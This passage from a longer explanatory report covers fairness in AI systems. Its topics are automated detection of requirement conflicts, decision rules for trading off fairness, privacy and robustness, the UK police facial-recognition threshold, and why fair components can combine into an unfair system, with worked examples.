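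The other two fairness patterns use similar rules. One produces a warning when a task with a fairness requirement receives anonymised versions of data it needs, since only some forms of anonymisation leave enough information for a fairness check. The other covers two decisions in a row, where the first may use an attribute that the second must not. In the paper's example, an insurer may consider gender when it sets a customer's tariff, but not when it sets the rate of reimbursement. If the tariff determines how the insurer calculates the reimbursement, gender also influences the reimbursement. The software reports a conflict when the explanatory data of the first task overlaps with the protected data of the second.

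### What the case study and the experiment found

Ramadan and colleagues tested the method on a model of remote healthcare, based on a case from an Italian children's hospital and extended with privacy and fairness requirements. They first searched the model by hand and found nine definite conflicts and 21 possible ones. The software found eight of the nine and all 21.

The software missed one conflict because detecting it required a pattern that compares sets of data, and the software did not yet include patterns of that type. All three fairness patterns are of that type, and the missed conflict was almost certainly the one in the organ-transplant example. The case study therefore supports the automated search for conflicts between privacy and security, but did not test it for fairness. The study also used only one model, and the people who wrote the catalogue decided which conflicts the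 software should find.

The software took 82 seconds to search the full model, which had 92 elements and 17 annotations. In earlier tests of the underlying search engine, search time grew in proportion to the number of activities but exponentially with the number of processes. A large organisation might therefore have to check its model in sections.

The study also included an experiment with 30 people, mostly students who had recently taken a course that covered BPMN. Participants received an explanation of the annotations and looked for conflicts by hand. They then saw the software's results and rated their helpfulness from 1 to 5.

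| | Definite conflicts | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer by hand | 17% | 34% |
| Wrong answer by hand | 72% | 28% |
| No answer | 10% | 38% |
| Rated the software's results 4 or 5 | 68% | 54% |

The low scores are good evidence that non-experts miss such conflicts, even with the relevant requirements in front of them. The two columns are not directly comparable because participants had to write down the definite conflicts themselves but chose the possible ones from a list.

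The evidence that the software helps is weaker. Participants rated screenshots of correct results and did not use the software on a new problem. They also did not have to annotate a model, which probably takes most of the effort in a real project. If an analyst forgets to mark the link between the database and the task as private, the software has nothing to compare and reports no conflict.

### Conflicts that only data can show

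A process model can show that a task lacks the data it needs, but not that two fairness criteria are incompatible for a particular population. Suppose the bank wants 80 percent precision and an 80 percent true positive rate in each group, as in the earlier two-group example, and also requires false positive rates within two percentage points of each other. It cannot meet all these requirements with that example's base rates of 50 and 20 percent. It can if the base rates are 22 and 20 percent, because the false positive rates are then 5.6 and 5 percent. The process diagram is the same in both cases because the same task reads the same data.

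The notation cannot express this conflict. It defines group fairness as demographic parity, where each group receives the same distribution of outcomes, and has no option for equal error rates or equal precision. The three fairness patterns also don't distinguish between requirements about individuals and requirements about groups, so the software would miss a conflict between those two as well.

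A SysML-style model could do better here because it can contain equations. An engineer could enter the formula for the false positive rate, connect it to the base rates in the latest data, and have the software recalculate whether the requirements are compatible. This would reveal the conflict before anyone trained a model, and again if the base rates later diverged.

But this works only for conflicts with a known formula. No general equation predicts how much accuracy a minority will lose when the bank trains its model with differential privacy, or how adversarial training will change a gap in true positive rates. A system model can record that these techniques affect the same component and specify a test, but the team still has to train the bank's model and run the test.

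### Developments since 2020

Ramadan's doctoral thesis, *Data Protection Assurance by Design* (2020), makes the conflict search part of a larger method. The method links the process model to a model of the software's architecture, so engineers can trace a requirement from a hospital's procedures to the component that must meet it. It also includes a separate analysis of individual fairness.

Ramadan, Konersmann and colleagues (2024) developed *MBFair*, a method for analysing individual fairness in software designs. Their tool translates a design into temporal logic, which describes what must hold as a program moves from one state to the next, and checks whether a protected characteristic can change the outcome. They applied it to a bank's services, a delivery system and a loan system. In a user study, analysts who examined the designs by hand had a 46 percent chance of overlooking real discrimination,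 which agrees with the earlier experiment's finding that manual checking is unreliable. But MBFair handles only software with explicit if-then rules, which excludes the bank's scoring model, and it does not cover group criteria.

Other researchers have concentrated on the fairness criteria themselves. *How fair are we?* (2024) presents MODNESS, a modelling language in which users can write existing or new definitions of fairness and have software assess them automatically. The paper tests it on social, financial, software-development and internet-of-things examples. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (Mendez and Kampik, 2025) proposes a common structure for fairness measures, so that people can compare definitions and apply them to a given scenario. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) continues this work. Such languages could give the process models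 the precise criterion they lack, one that software can calculate from data. To reveal conflicts with privacy or security, they would have to be connected to a model of the whole system.

In their 2025 paper on fairness requirements, Ramadan and colleagues acknowledge that the 2020 method deals with fairness only as a goal and does not help anyone specify it. To fill this gap, they plan a framework that would store legal and technical knowledge about fairness as a network of linked concepts, use it to help engineers complete a requirements template, and then check the design.

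Their example is a loan system that sends applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If income is closely related to age, older and younger applicants may receive different treatment, even if each model performs well on its own. The planned check would detect this from the design alone. It could also trace data between components. For example, a bank may have to use nationality when it checks customers for money laundering. If it passes the resulting risk score to a model that sets credit limits, nationality can influence those limits too.

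The plan is to test designs on artificial data with realistic statistical patterns, because data-protection law restricts the collection of sensitive data. These tests could show that income determines which model assesses an applicant, but not how often applicants in each group actually repay. The bank would need real outcomes to find out whether its fairness criteria conflict.

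## Choosing when the requirements cannot all be met

Once the bank's engineers know that the requirements conflict, someone has to decide which design, if any, is good enough. Organisations often use a formula that combines several measurements into one verdict, but two reasonable formulas can produce opposite verdicts on the same design.

### Putting the measurements on one scale

The bank measures fairness as a gap in percentage points, privacy as ε and robustness as accuracy under attack. In *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues (2024) compare adding up such quantities to combining "oranges and apples". They propose that engineers arrange the properties in a tree, find a measurement for each, convert the measurements to a common scale that reflects a stakeholder's preferences, and then combine them.

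How the bank converts measurements into scores can decide which design comes out ahead. Suppose one design has a fairness gap of 2 points and an ε of 8, and another has a gap of 4 points and an ε of 2. If the bank scores fairness as 1 − gap/10 and privacy as 1 − ε/10, the first design gets 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gets 0.6 and 0.8. The second design has the better average, 0.7 against 0.5. But if the bank takes 50 as the worst possible ε instead of 10, the privacy scores become 0.84 and 0.96, and the first design has the better average, 0.82 against 0.78.

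### Four decision rules

In this example, the bank has agreed on its scales and has three designs to choose from. It requires an overall score of at least 0.65. The last column uses a method explained below.

| Design | Fairness | Robustness | Privacy | Average | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

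The simplest rule is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, it is the average. Design A averages (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7 and passes, because its robustness and privacy make up for its poor fairness. That is reasonable only if one property can substitute for another, and an applicant who is wrongly flagged gains little from the system's resistance to attacks.

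A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose three other designs score as follows on fairness and robustness: X gets 0.9 and 0.2, Y gets 0.5 and 0.5, and Z gets 0.2 and 0.9. If fairness has weight w and robustness has weight 1 − w, X scores 0.2 + 0.7w, Z scores 0.9 − 0.7w, and Y always scores 0.5. At w = 0.5, X and Z both score 0.55, and at any other weight one of them scores higher than that. A weighted sum therefore never selects Y, even though neither X nor Z is better than Y on both properties. On a graph of the two scores, Y lies below the straight line between X and Z, and a weighted sum cannot select a point below such a line.

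This matters in training as well as in the final choice. In *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, Pfau and Jung (2024) describe how developers add a weighted penalty, for example for unfairness, to the average error that training minimises. They treat this as equivalent to restricting the models that training may choose from, but the equivalence can fail where there is a dent. Every model that is best under some penalty is also best under some limit on unfairness, but a model that is best under a limit may not be best under any penalty. A developer who tries a hundred penalty weights and gets only extreme models could wrongly conclude that no compromise exists.

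The bank could instead set a minimum score for each property and, among the designs that meet every minimum, choose the one that scores highest on a single property. With a minimum of 0.5 on every property, A fails because of its fairness score. B and C pass, and the bank would choose B if it wants the most robust design. One weakness of this rule is that a fairness score of 0.49 fails and 0.50 passes, even if the measurement error is larger than the difference. Another is that the rule gives no credit for fairness above the minimum, so a design with fairness of 0.50 and robustness of 0.81 would beat B despite B's higher fairness score.

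A third approach leaves the choice to people. Engineers remove every design that another design matches or beats on all properties, and show the decision-makers the rest, which form the Pareto frontier. They remove C because B is more robust and otherwise equal. The decision-makers then see that moving from A to B raises fairness by 0.3 but lowers robustness by 0.1 and privacy by 0.2.

Giving a committee only the designs on the frontier works well with two or three properties but not with many. If 100 designs had random, unrelated scores, about 5 would be on the frontier with two properties, 14 with three and 59 with six. Reducing 100 options to 59 gives the committee little help. The frontier also includes only designs the engineers thought of trying, and some may be on it because of lucky test results.

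The fourth rule allows for interactions. Awadid and colleagues note that criteria often overlap or depend on each other, which a weighted sum ignores. The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, assigns a value to every combination of properties instead of a weight to each one. For a set of properties S, μ(S) is the value of a system that is perfect on those properties and scores zero on the others. The value is 0 for no properties and 1 for all of them, and adding a property never lowers it. With the n scores sorted from lowest to highest as s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, and s₀ = 0, the overall score is

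C = Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁) × μ(Aᵢ), summed from i = 1 to n

where Aᵢ contains the property with score sᵢ and all those ranked above it. Suppose the bank values any single property at 0.3, robustness and privacy together at only 0.4, and fairness with either of them at 0.7. Design A scores at least 0.3 on everything, which contributes 0.3 × 1. Only robustness and privacy rise from 0.3 to 0.9, which contributes 0.6 × 0.4. The total is 0.54, so A fails. Design B gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.67 and passes.

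A weighted sum with weights of 0.6 for fairness and 0.2 for each of the other properties would also reject A, again giving it 0.54. But it would accept a design with 0.9 on fairness and 0.3 on both robustness and privacy, giving it 0.66. The Choquet integral gives that design 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.48, so it penalises designs whether fairness is much higher or much lower than the other properties.

The method requires many judgments. With n properties, someone has to supply 2ⁿ − 2 values, which is 6 for three properties and 62 for the six groups of properties that Confiance.ai uses. Allowing interactions only between pairs reduces the 62 to 20. Few people have a settled opinion on how good a perfectly private, perfectly robust and completely unfair loan system would be. A rejected applicant would also struggle to follow the calculation. The method still allows some compensation. With the values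 above, a design with perfect robustness and privacy passes with a fairness score of 0.42, which is below the earlier floor.

A sensible approach for the bank is to set minimum levels for the requirements it is unwilling to trade off, then show decision-makers the designs that meet those minimums and can't be improved on one requirement without getting worse on another. A single weighted score is most useful afterwards, for checking whether the preferred design still ranks highest when the weights change.

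### Where weights come from

Engineers used quality function deployment to weigh competing needs long before they applied it to AI. The method uses a table with stakeholders' needs in the rows and technical features in the columns. Each need has an importance rating, and each cell contains a number for how strongly the feature affects the need. Multiplying each cell's number by the need's importance and adding up each column gives the feature's priority. Fuller versions also record which features help or hinder each other.

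Adegoke (2024), in *How Engineers Can Prevent Bias in AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, proposes adding fairness as a need. A self-driving car's camera must capture dark skin about as well as light skin, or the car may put some pedestrians at greater risk. Adegoke suggests rating the link between the camera and fairness 10 out of 10, which would discourage the manufacturer from saving money on a worse camera. The learned model also has a strong link to fairness, while the system that steers and brakes has a weak one. All the other numbers in this version are invented.

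| Need (importance) | Camera | Learned model | Steering and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (4) | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Safety (5) | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Comfort (3) | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Priority | 78 | 81 | 76 |

If the team lowers the importance of fairness from 4 to 3, the priorities become 68, 73 and 75. This one-point change, which nobody could defend with evidence, moves steering and brakes from last place to first. The link strengths are equally hard to justify. An engineer may be confident that the camera affects fairness more than the brakes do, but not that its effect is exactly ten times as large, which is how the multiplication treats it.

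The table is still useful for prompting a team to ask which parts of the system affect fairness and to record the answer early. A team that wants to use the totals should vary every number within a plausible range and rely only on rankings that do not change.

### When no design is acceptable

When a minimum level is set for each requirement, there may be no design that meets them all. This is useful to know, but a rule that picks the design with the highest weighted sum would never reveal it, because some design always has the highest sum.

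The engineers then need to find out why the set is empty. The fairness criteria may be mathematically incompatible for the bank's applicants, in which case more training will not help. If they are compatible, the search may have missed a suitable model. Ordinary training methods are not guaranteed to find the best model, so their failure does not prove that no suitable model exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* surveys methods that state requirements as explicit constraints and can prove that no model satisfies them. Such a proof covers only the type of model and the data that the engineers specified, so a different type of model or better data could still succeed. Many of these constraint problems become very hard to solve as they grow, but one major type of solver is between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s.

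The next step is to loosen one minimum requirement at a time. Suppose a fairness tolerance of three percentage points instead of two would allow several designs, but even a much weaker privacy guarantee would allow none. The bank then knows that the fairness tolerance is the obstacle and which designs relaxing it would allow. The bank could also narrow a requirement, for example by using a causal model to forbid only certain influences, or change what happens after a flag so that the same errors do less harm. If none of these changes is acceptable, the bank should not deploy the system.

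### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Much of the pressure to relax fairness floors comes from the belief that fairness reduces accuracy. Experiments have found such losses, including a six-point drop in the accuracy of Duddu, Szyller and Asokan's income model. There is also reason to expect them, because once developers have found the most accurate model of a given type, adding a constraint cannot improve accuracy on the same data and may reduce it.

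The opposing argument is that many models are almost equally accurate, but some are fairer than others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose average error on the training data is within a chosen margin of the lowest achievable. Such sets are common where outcomes are hard to predict, as with reoffending. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) uses the term "fairness multiplicity" for similarly accurate models that meet different fairness criteria, or meet the same one to different degrees.

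Suppose two groups each contain 500 applicants who would repay. One model wrongly flags 75 of these applicants as risky in group A and 25 in group B. Another wrongly flags 50 in each group. If both models miss the same number of risky loans, they are equally accurate, but the gap in false positive rates is 10 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second.

Both sides can therefore be right. A constraint has to reduce accuracy only if the current model is already on the frontier, and a developer who has optimised only for accuracy has no reason to expect that. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) similarly argues that models are unlikely to be fair, robust or interpretable unless developers define these properties and optimise for them. Some of the measured loss of accuracy may also come from the choice of method, as in Smola and Smola's tests. But multiplicity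 does not guarantee that a sufficiently fair model exists within the margin. Whether one does depends on the data, the criterion and how small a difference in accuracy the bank counts as "almost equal", so the bank has to search for one.

If the bank compares models on 1,000 test applicants and their accuracy is about 88 percent, the standard error of each accuracy estimate is about one percentage point, so two models that appear tied may really differ. If it compares 200 models and picks the one with the smallest fairness gap, that gap probably looks small partly because of luck. The bank needs to measure the chosen model again on applicants whose data it didn't use to make the choice.

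Multiplicity also makes it hard to tell an applicant that the evidence required a flag, since an equally accurate model may disagree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* discusses "self-consistency", which measures how stable a prediction is across models trained in the same way on different samples of the same size. If 60 of 100 such models flag her and 40 do not, two models picked at random agree about her only about 52 percent of the time. The bank has a good reason to choose the fairest model, but her result still depends on that choice. The bank could send cases like hers to a human reviewer.

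### The less discriminatory alternative

The American legal concept of a "less discriminatory alternative" fits this situation. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. Usually, the claimant first shows the disproportionate harm, and the company can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate need. The claimant can still win by showing that an alternative practice would meet that need with less harm.

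*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* describes a proposal by Black and colleagues to apply this doctrine to model multiplicity. Companies would search among equally accurate models for ones that reduce discriminatory outcomes. An alternative would have to perform as well as a baseline model that the company already considers fit to deploy. A bank could then not defend a biased model just by showing that it predicts well. It would also have to consider whether another model predicts equally well and does less harm.

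It is hard to decide how far a company must search for a better alternative. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* explains that listing a whole Rashomon set is generally infeasible, so researchers either sample from it or search it for models with a desired property. A company can therefore rarely prove that no better alternative exists, and a claimant without the company's data can rarely find one. A company that never looks can also truthfully say that it knows of none. The doctrine's reach depends on the statute and on how willing the authorities are to enforce it. Whatever the law requires, the bank can record which models it compared, on what data, and how much accuracy it was prepared to give up.

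### The match threshold in British police searches

British police faced such a choice when setting the threshold in their facial recognition software. To identify an unknown person, they compare an image, such as one from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month in the Police National Database. The software scores how similar two faces are, and the results include only photographs that score at or above the threshold. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any match to an investigating officer, who looks for other evidence.

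The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches with images of 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 photographs, balanced by sex and ethnic group. In 3,513 searches, the database contained the person, and the hit rate below is the share of these that returned the right person among the top two results. In 3,914 searches, it did not, and the false positive rate is the share of these that returned anyone.

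| Threshold | Hit rate: White | Asian | Black | False positive rate: White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 96.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.3% | 97.9% | 86.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A false positive mainly affects the person the software wrongly returns, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search image. At a threshold of 0.90, the software returned no false positives, but its hit rates were no longer close. It found 97.9 percent of Asian, 91.3 percent of White and 86.9 percent of Black volunteers. The strictest setting removed the inequality in false positives but created one in hit rates, though failing to identify someone is a different harm from wrongly suspecting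 them.

The choice of measure affects which threshold is preferable here too. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 shrank the gap in false positive rates between Black and White volunteers from 39 percentage points to about 5. It also raised the ratio between those rates from about 4 to more than 100, although the White rate at 0.80 is so close to zero that the ratio is very uncertain. A requirement limiting the difference would favour 0.80, while one limiting the ratio would favour 0.70, where every group has more false positives.

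On these figures, 0.85 looks like a good compromise. The laboratory considered the differences in false positive rates at that setting too small to be statistically significant. However, the test included only 60 Black women, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The police instead returned to a lower threshold. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to council documents the reporters saw, the higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a drop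 from 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500.

The Home Office and the council would not tell the reporters which threshold they now use. The Home Office's *Summary* states that, at the operational setting, the software returns the true match in over 99 percent of searches where one exists. On the laboratory's images, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, or no threshold.

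The fall from 56 to 14 percent does not show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, the overall hit rate fell only to 91.9 percent, even at the 0.90 threshold. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, and poor images from security cameras may get low scores even when the match is correct, so the real loss could be much larger. But some of the missing results must have been false matches, which waste officers' time and expose innocent people to suspicion. The police could have estimated what share were false by following up a sample of the results the higher threshold removed. According to the council documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a wrong match.

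The trade-off was also partly due to old software. The police were using version 5.5 of a Cognitec product whose current version was 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that upgrades had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a different algorithm that, according to its summary, police can use at settings with no significant variation between groups. In effect, the Home Office looked for a less discriminatory alternative, but only after the police had accepted the trade-off for a time.

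### Who may set the weights

The police chiefs who chose the threshold were responsible for the forces that wanted more leads, and people with a duty to scrutinise such choices did not know about the problem. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed not to have been told earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, concluded that the technology had gone into use without adequate safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*, the commissioners also said that the police cannot be left to assess their own work.

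There is a case for leaving such settings to engineers, who know which combinations are possible, how uncertain the measurements are and how a threshold from a laboratory test might perform on poor images. A committee that does not understand the measures may demand criteria that contradict each other, or insist on a small ratio and so cause more errors for everyone. Systems also need hundreds of settings, and no public body could debate them all.

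The case against letting engineers decide is that expertise in measuring errors gives nobody the authority to choose who should bear them. How many extra false matches among Black women would justify one more solved burglary is a moral and political question. An employer that wants leads or profitable loans can also influence the engineers' choice of weights without stating a preference. The people whom the system may wrongly flag rarely take part in the decision. Moving it from engineers to the users, who in this case were the police, does not solve these problems.

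It is better to divide the work. Engineers should calculate the consequences of each option, rule out impossible combinations and report which weights change the result. People accountable to those affected should set the floors and approve the important weights, preferably before they know which design will pass. Otherwise a floor can be dropped as soon as it becomes inconvenient, as the higher police threshold was after a month.

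Britain is moving some way towards this. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, the government announced plans for legislation on police use of face recognition and similar technologies, with an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. To judge a threshold, this body would need each group's error rates at the setting the police actually use, measured on images like those they search with.

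## Why fair components do not guarantee a fair system

An AI system can fail a fairness test even when every part of it passes its own. This matters once a bank has decided how much unfairness it will tolerate, because its engineers then have to divide the work of staying within that limit among the system's parts. They can't do this by giving each part an allowance, as they could with a car's weight, because the unfairness of the parts doesn't add up to the unfairness of the whole the way weight does.

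### Dividing one requirement among five parts

Suppose the bank's requirement covers its final decisions. Among applicants who would repay, the shares it refuses in two groups may differ by at most two percentage points. The engineers turn this into five smaller requirements:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Data | Repayment records are equally reliable for both groups |
| Model | A given score means the same risk in both groups |
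| Threshold | The bank flags the same share of good applicants in both groups |
| Reviewers | Reviewers clear the same share of flags in both groups |
| Appeals | Appeals succeed equally often in both groups |

Each group has 1,000 applicants who would repay, and the base rates are equal. The system flags 100 of these good applicants in each group, along with 100 risky ones. Reviewers clear 60 of the 200 flagged applicants in each group, including 50 good applicants in group A and 30 in group B. The bank therefore refuses 50 good applicants in group A and 70 in group B. Of these, 40 percent appeal in group A and 20 percent in group B, and half the appeals succeed. That leaves 40 good applicants wrongly refused in group A and 63 in group B, or 4.0 and 6.3 percent of those who would repay. The system misses its requirement by 0.3 percentage points even though every component meets its own.

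The reviewers' requirement counted cleared flags regardless of whether the reviewers had cleared the right people, and the appeals requirement left out everyone who never appealed. Better wording would fix both, but the small differences that each requirement permits can still multiply. If good applicants in group B are 1.2 times as likely to get a flag, 1.2 times as likely to have it upheld and 1.2 times as likely to go without a successful appeal, they are about 1.7 times as likely to end up refused.

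### Two stages that each pass half of each group

A system can also treat groups unequally when each of its components passes the same share of every group. Suppose applicants must pass an automated check and then an interview, and each stage, tested alone on everyone, passes 50 of the 100 people in each group. In group A, both stages pass the same 50 people, so 50 percent get through. In group B, the results of the two stages are unrelated, so the interview passes half of the 50 who passed the check, and 25 percent get through.

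If the stages pass shares p₁ and p₂ of a group, the share that passes both is

p₁ × p₂ + c

where c is the covariance, which is positive when the same people tend to pass both stages. Here it is 0.25 in group A and zero in group B. With pass rates of 50 percent, the final share could be anything from zero to 50 percent, and neither stage's own pass rate reveals which.

This could happen if group A's applicants have long credit histories that both stages assess the same way, while group B's have short ones, so each stage relies on different, limited evidence. The bank would discover the problem if it tested the interview only on people who had passed the check, because the pass rates would then be 100 percent for group A and 50 percent for group B.

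Testing parts separately can also make a system look unfair when its overall pass rates are equal. If the check passes 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, and the interview then passes 40 percent of those left in group A and 60 percent of those left in group B, 24 percent of each group pass both stages.

### What Dwork and Ilvento proved

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the theoretical study of composition, in which fair components are combined into a larger system. It mostly uses individual fairness. For each task, it assumes a distance D(u, v) between any two people u and v, which ranges from 0, if they are alike for that task, to 1. A component is fair if any two people's chances of a positive outcome differ by no more than the distance between them.

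The main example is online advertising, where several advertisers compete for one space on a user's screen. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, so the employer bids to show its advert to each of them 80 percent of the time. A seller of household goods bids for Ana 70 percent of the time and for Ben 20 percent, which is fair for that task because Ana is much more likely to buy. If the seller always outbids the employer, the job advert appears only when the employer bids and the seller doesn't. Ana therefore sees it 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percent, of the time, and Ben sees it 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of the time. Each advertiser treats Ana and Ben fairly, but together their bids result in Ben seeing the job advert far more often.

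Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks in which people differ, and any rule for choosing between competing bids, some pair of fair components produces an unfair system. The theorem does not show that every pair is unfair, but they expect such failures to be common in practice. To prevent them, they propose choosing an advertiser at random first, then running only that advertiser's component. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Ben both see the job advert 40 percent of the time. However, more spaces stay empty, and the chance that Ana sees any advert falls from 94 to 75 percent in this example.

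Other systems give people several chances at the same thing. Suppose two students differ by 0.1 in qualification, and every college admits one with probability 30 percent and the other with probability 20 percent. If both apply to two colleges, their chances of at least one offer are 51 and 36 percent, a difference of 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 difference in qualification justifies. With probabilities of 80 and 70 percent, the difference shrinks to 0.05. Dwork and Ilvento show that adding another fair college keeps the system fair if everyone already has at least an even chance of an offer and the new college also gives everyone one.

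Group criteria can be misleading here. In another of their examples, a component accepts everyone in one group with a probability of 75 percent. In the other group, it accepts half the people with certainty and the rest with a probability of 50 percent, which also averages 75 percent. After two attempts, 93.75 percent of the first group and 87.5 percent of the second have been accepted at least once. An auditor would report a new gap between the groups, although no two people's chances are further apart than before.

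The auditor would miss a more worrying case. Suppose the household seller bids most for new mothers, and the employer notices that its advert reaches too few women. The employer then bids more for women in general and wins those the seller does not want. Its advert reaches equal shares of men and women, but hardly any new mothers. The employer may be unable to detect this, because collecting data on parenthood can be illegal in recruitment.

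Fairness is also harder to achieve when places are limited, because accepting one person reduces another's chances. If a company considers candidates in the order they apply, people with friends on the staff have an advantage because they hear about the job first, even if the company assesses each candidate fairly. Considering the whole pool in random order solves this. But Dwork and Ilvento prove that no fair procedure exists when candidates may arrive in the worst possible order and their number is unknown.

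Later research covers whole sequences of decisions. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (2020) distinguishes work by Bower and colleagues, who judge a sequence by how it treats groups at the end, from work on feedback loops, in which one decision changes the data or circumstances for the next.

### Reviewers as a component

Human reviewers are harder to test separately because they react to the rest of the system. They may accept a high risk score for one group and question the same score for another, just as the police officers acted only on the crime predictions that matched their prejudices. A bank will not detect this if it tests the model alone or tests the reviewers without the model.

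An experiment can show whether a gap between groups comes from how reviewers use the risk score. In the example with five parts, reviewers upheld 50 percent of the wrong flags in group A and 70 percent in group B. The bank could give reviewers flagged applications from past years, whose outcomes it knows, and show the risk score on a random half of them. If reviewers uphold 60 percent of wrong flags in both groups without the score, but 50 and 70 percent with it, the gap comes from how they use the score. If the gap is the same either way, the cause is more likely to be the files or the reviewers' own judgment, and redesigning the screen that shows the score will not help.

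The bank could instead adjust the model to compensate, so that it wrongly flags only 71 good applicants in group B rather than 100. Reviewers would then refuse about 50 in each group. But this requires a different threshold for each group, and it stops working as soon as reviewers change their habits.

### When decisions become training data

A small initial imbalance can persist or grow when a system learns from its own decisions. Suppose that 10 percent of applications in each of two groups contain a false statement, and the bank has time to check 1,000 applications a year. In the first year, it checks 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and finds 60 and 40 false statements. If it divides the next year's checks in proportion to these findings, it will again check 600 and 400, and each year's records will seem to confirm that split.

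If it instead moves 100 checks each year to the group with more findings, the imbalance grows:

| Year | Checks in A | Checks in B | Found in A | Found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 70 | 30 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 |

In the third year, the bank finds four times as many false statements in group A as in group B, although the groups behave identically. If the bank divided the number of false statements found by the number of applications checked, it would get 10 percent for both groups. This correction works only if the bank picks applications at random within each group. If a model picks the most suspicious applications, the rates also depend on how well it detects false statements in each group, so the bank needs to reserve some checks for a random sample.

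### Systems built around a language model

A system built around a language model often has parts that developers buy or update separately. Suppose the bank introduces an assistant that answers applicants' questions in English and Spanish. A retrieval component finds the relevant policy document, the language model writes an answer from it, and a filter blocks answers that look like unauthorised financial advice. The bank tests each part alone on 1,000 questions in each language, always giving it correct input. Each part handles 90 percent of the questions correctly in both languages.

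If all three parts fail on the same 100 English questions, the assistant answers 900 of 1,000 correctly. If their failures in Spanish are unrelated, it answers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the questions correctly, or 729. This gap of 17 percentage points has the same cause as the gap in the two-stage example, and the three component tests do not reveal it. A tool that looks up applicants' records would add another step where failures could overlap in one language but not the other.

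To find the cause, engineers can run matched questions through the whole assistant and then replace one part's output at a time with a correct one. If supplying the right document closes most of the gap, they should fix retrieval first. They have to repeat the whole test after any update, because a new version of a part may still score 90 percent but fail on different questions.

### Meta's system for housing adverts

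Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs an advertising auction much like the one that Dwork and Ilvento describe. Even if an advertiser chooses a balanced audience, Meta's algorithms may show the advert mostly to one group. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, alleging that these algorithms relied partly on protected attributes to decide who received housing adverts (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*). Meta settled within days, paid a penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. It launched the system for US housing adverts in January 2023 and had extended it to US job and credit adverts by that October, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023).

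The system compares an advert's eligible audience, the users who match the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any advert on Meta, with its actual audience, the users who see that advert. Meta counts impressions, meaning each time an advert appears on a screen, and works out each group's share of them in both audiences. It then takes half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares and calls the result variance, though this differs from the statistical term. If men and women each account for 50 percent of eligible impressions, but men receive 40 percent of the actual ones and women 60 percent, the variance is (10 + 10)/2, or 10 percent. To remove it, Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men.

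Users state their own sex, but Meta does not store their race. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta estimates the racial make-up of an audience. Meta collects impressions in batches and uses census statistics to estimate race from each user's surname and postal area. It then adds random noise to each batch's totals, for differential privacy, and keeps only those noisy totals. Each batch adds new noise, but the noise shrinks relative to the total as impressions accumulate.

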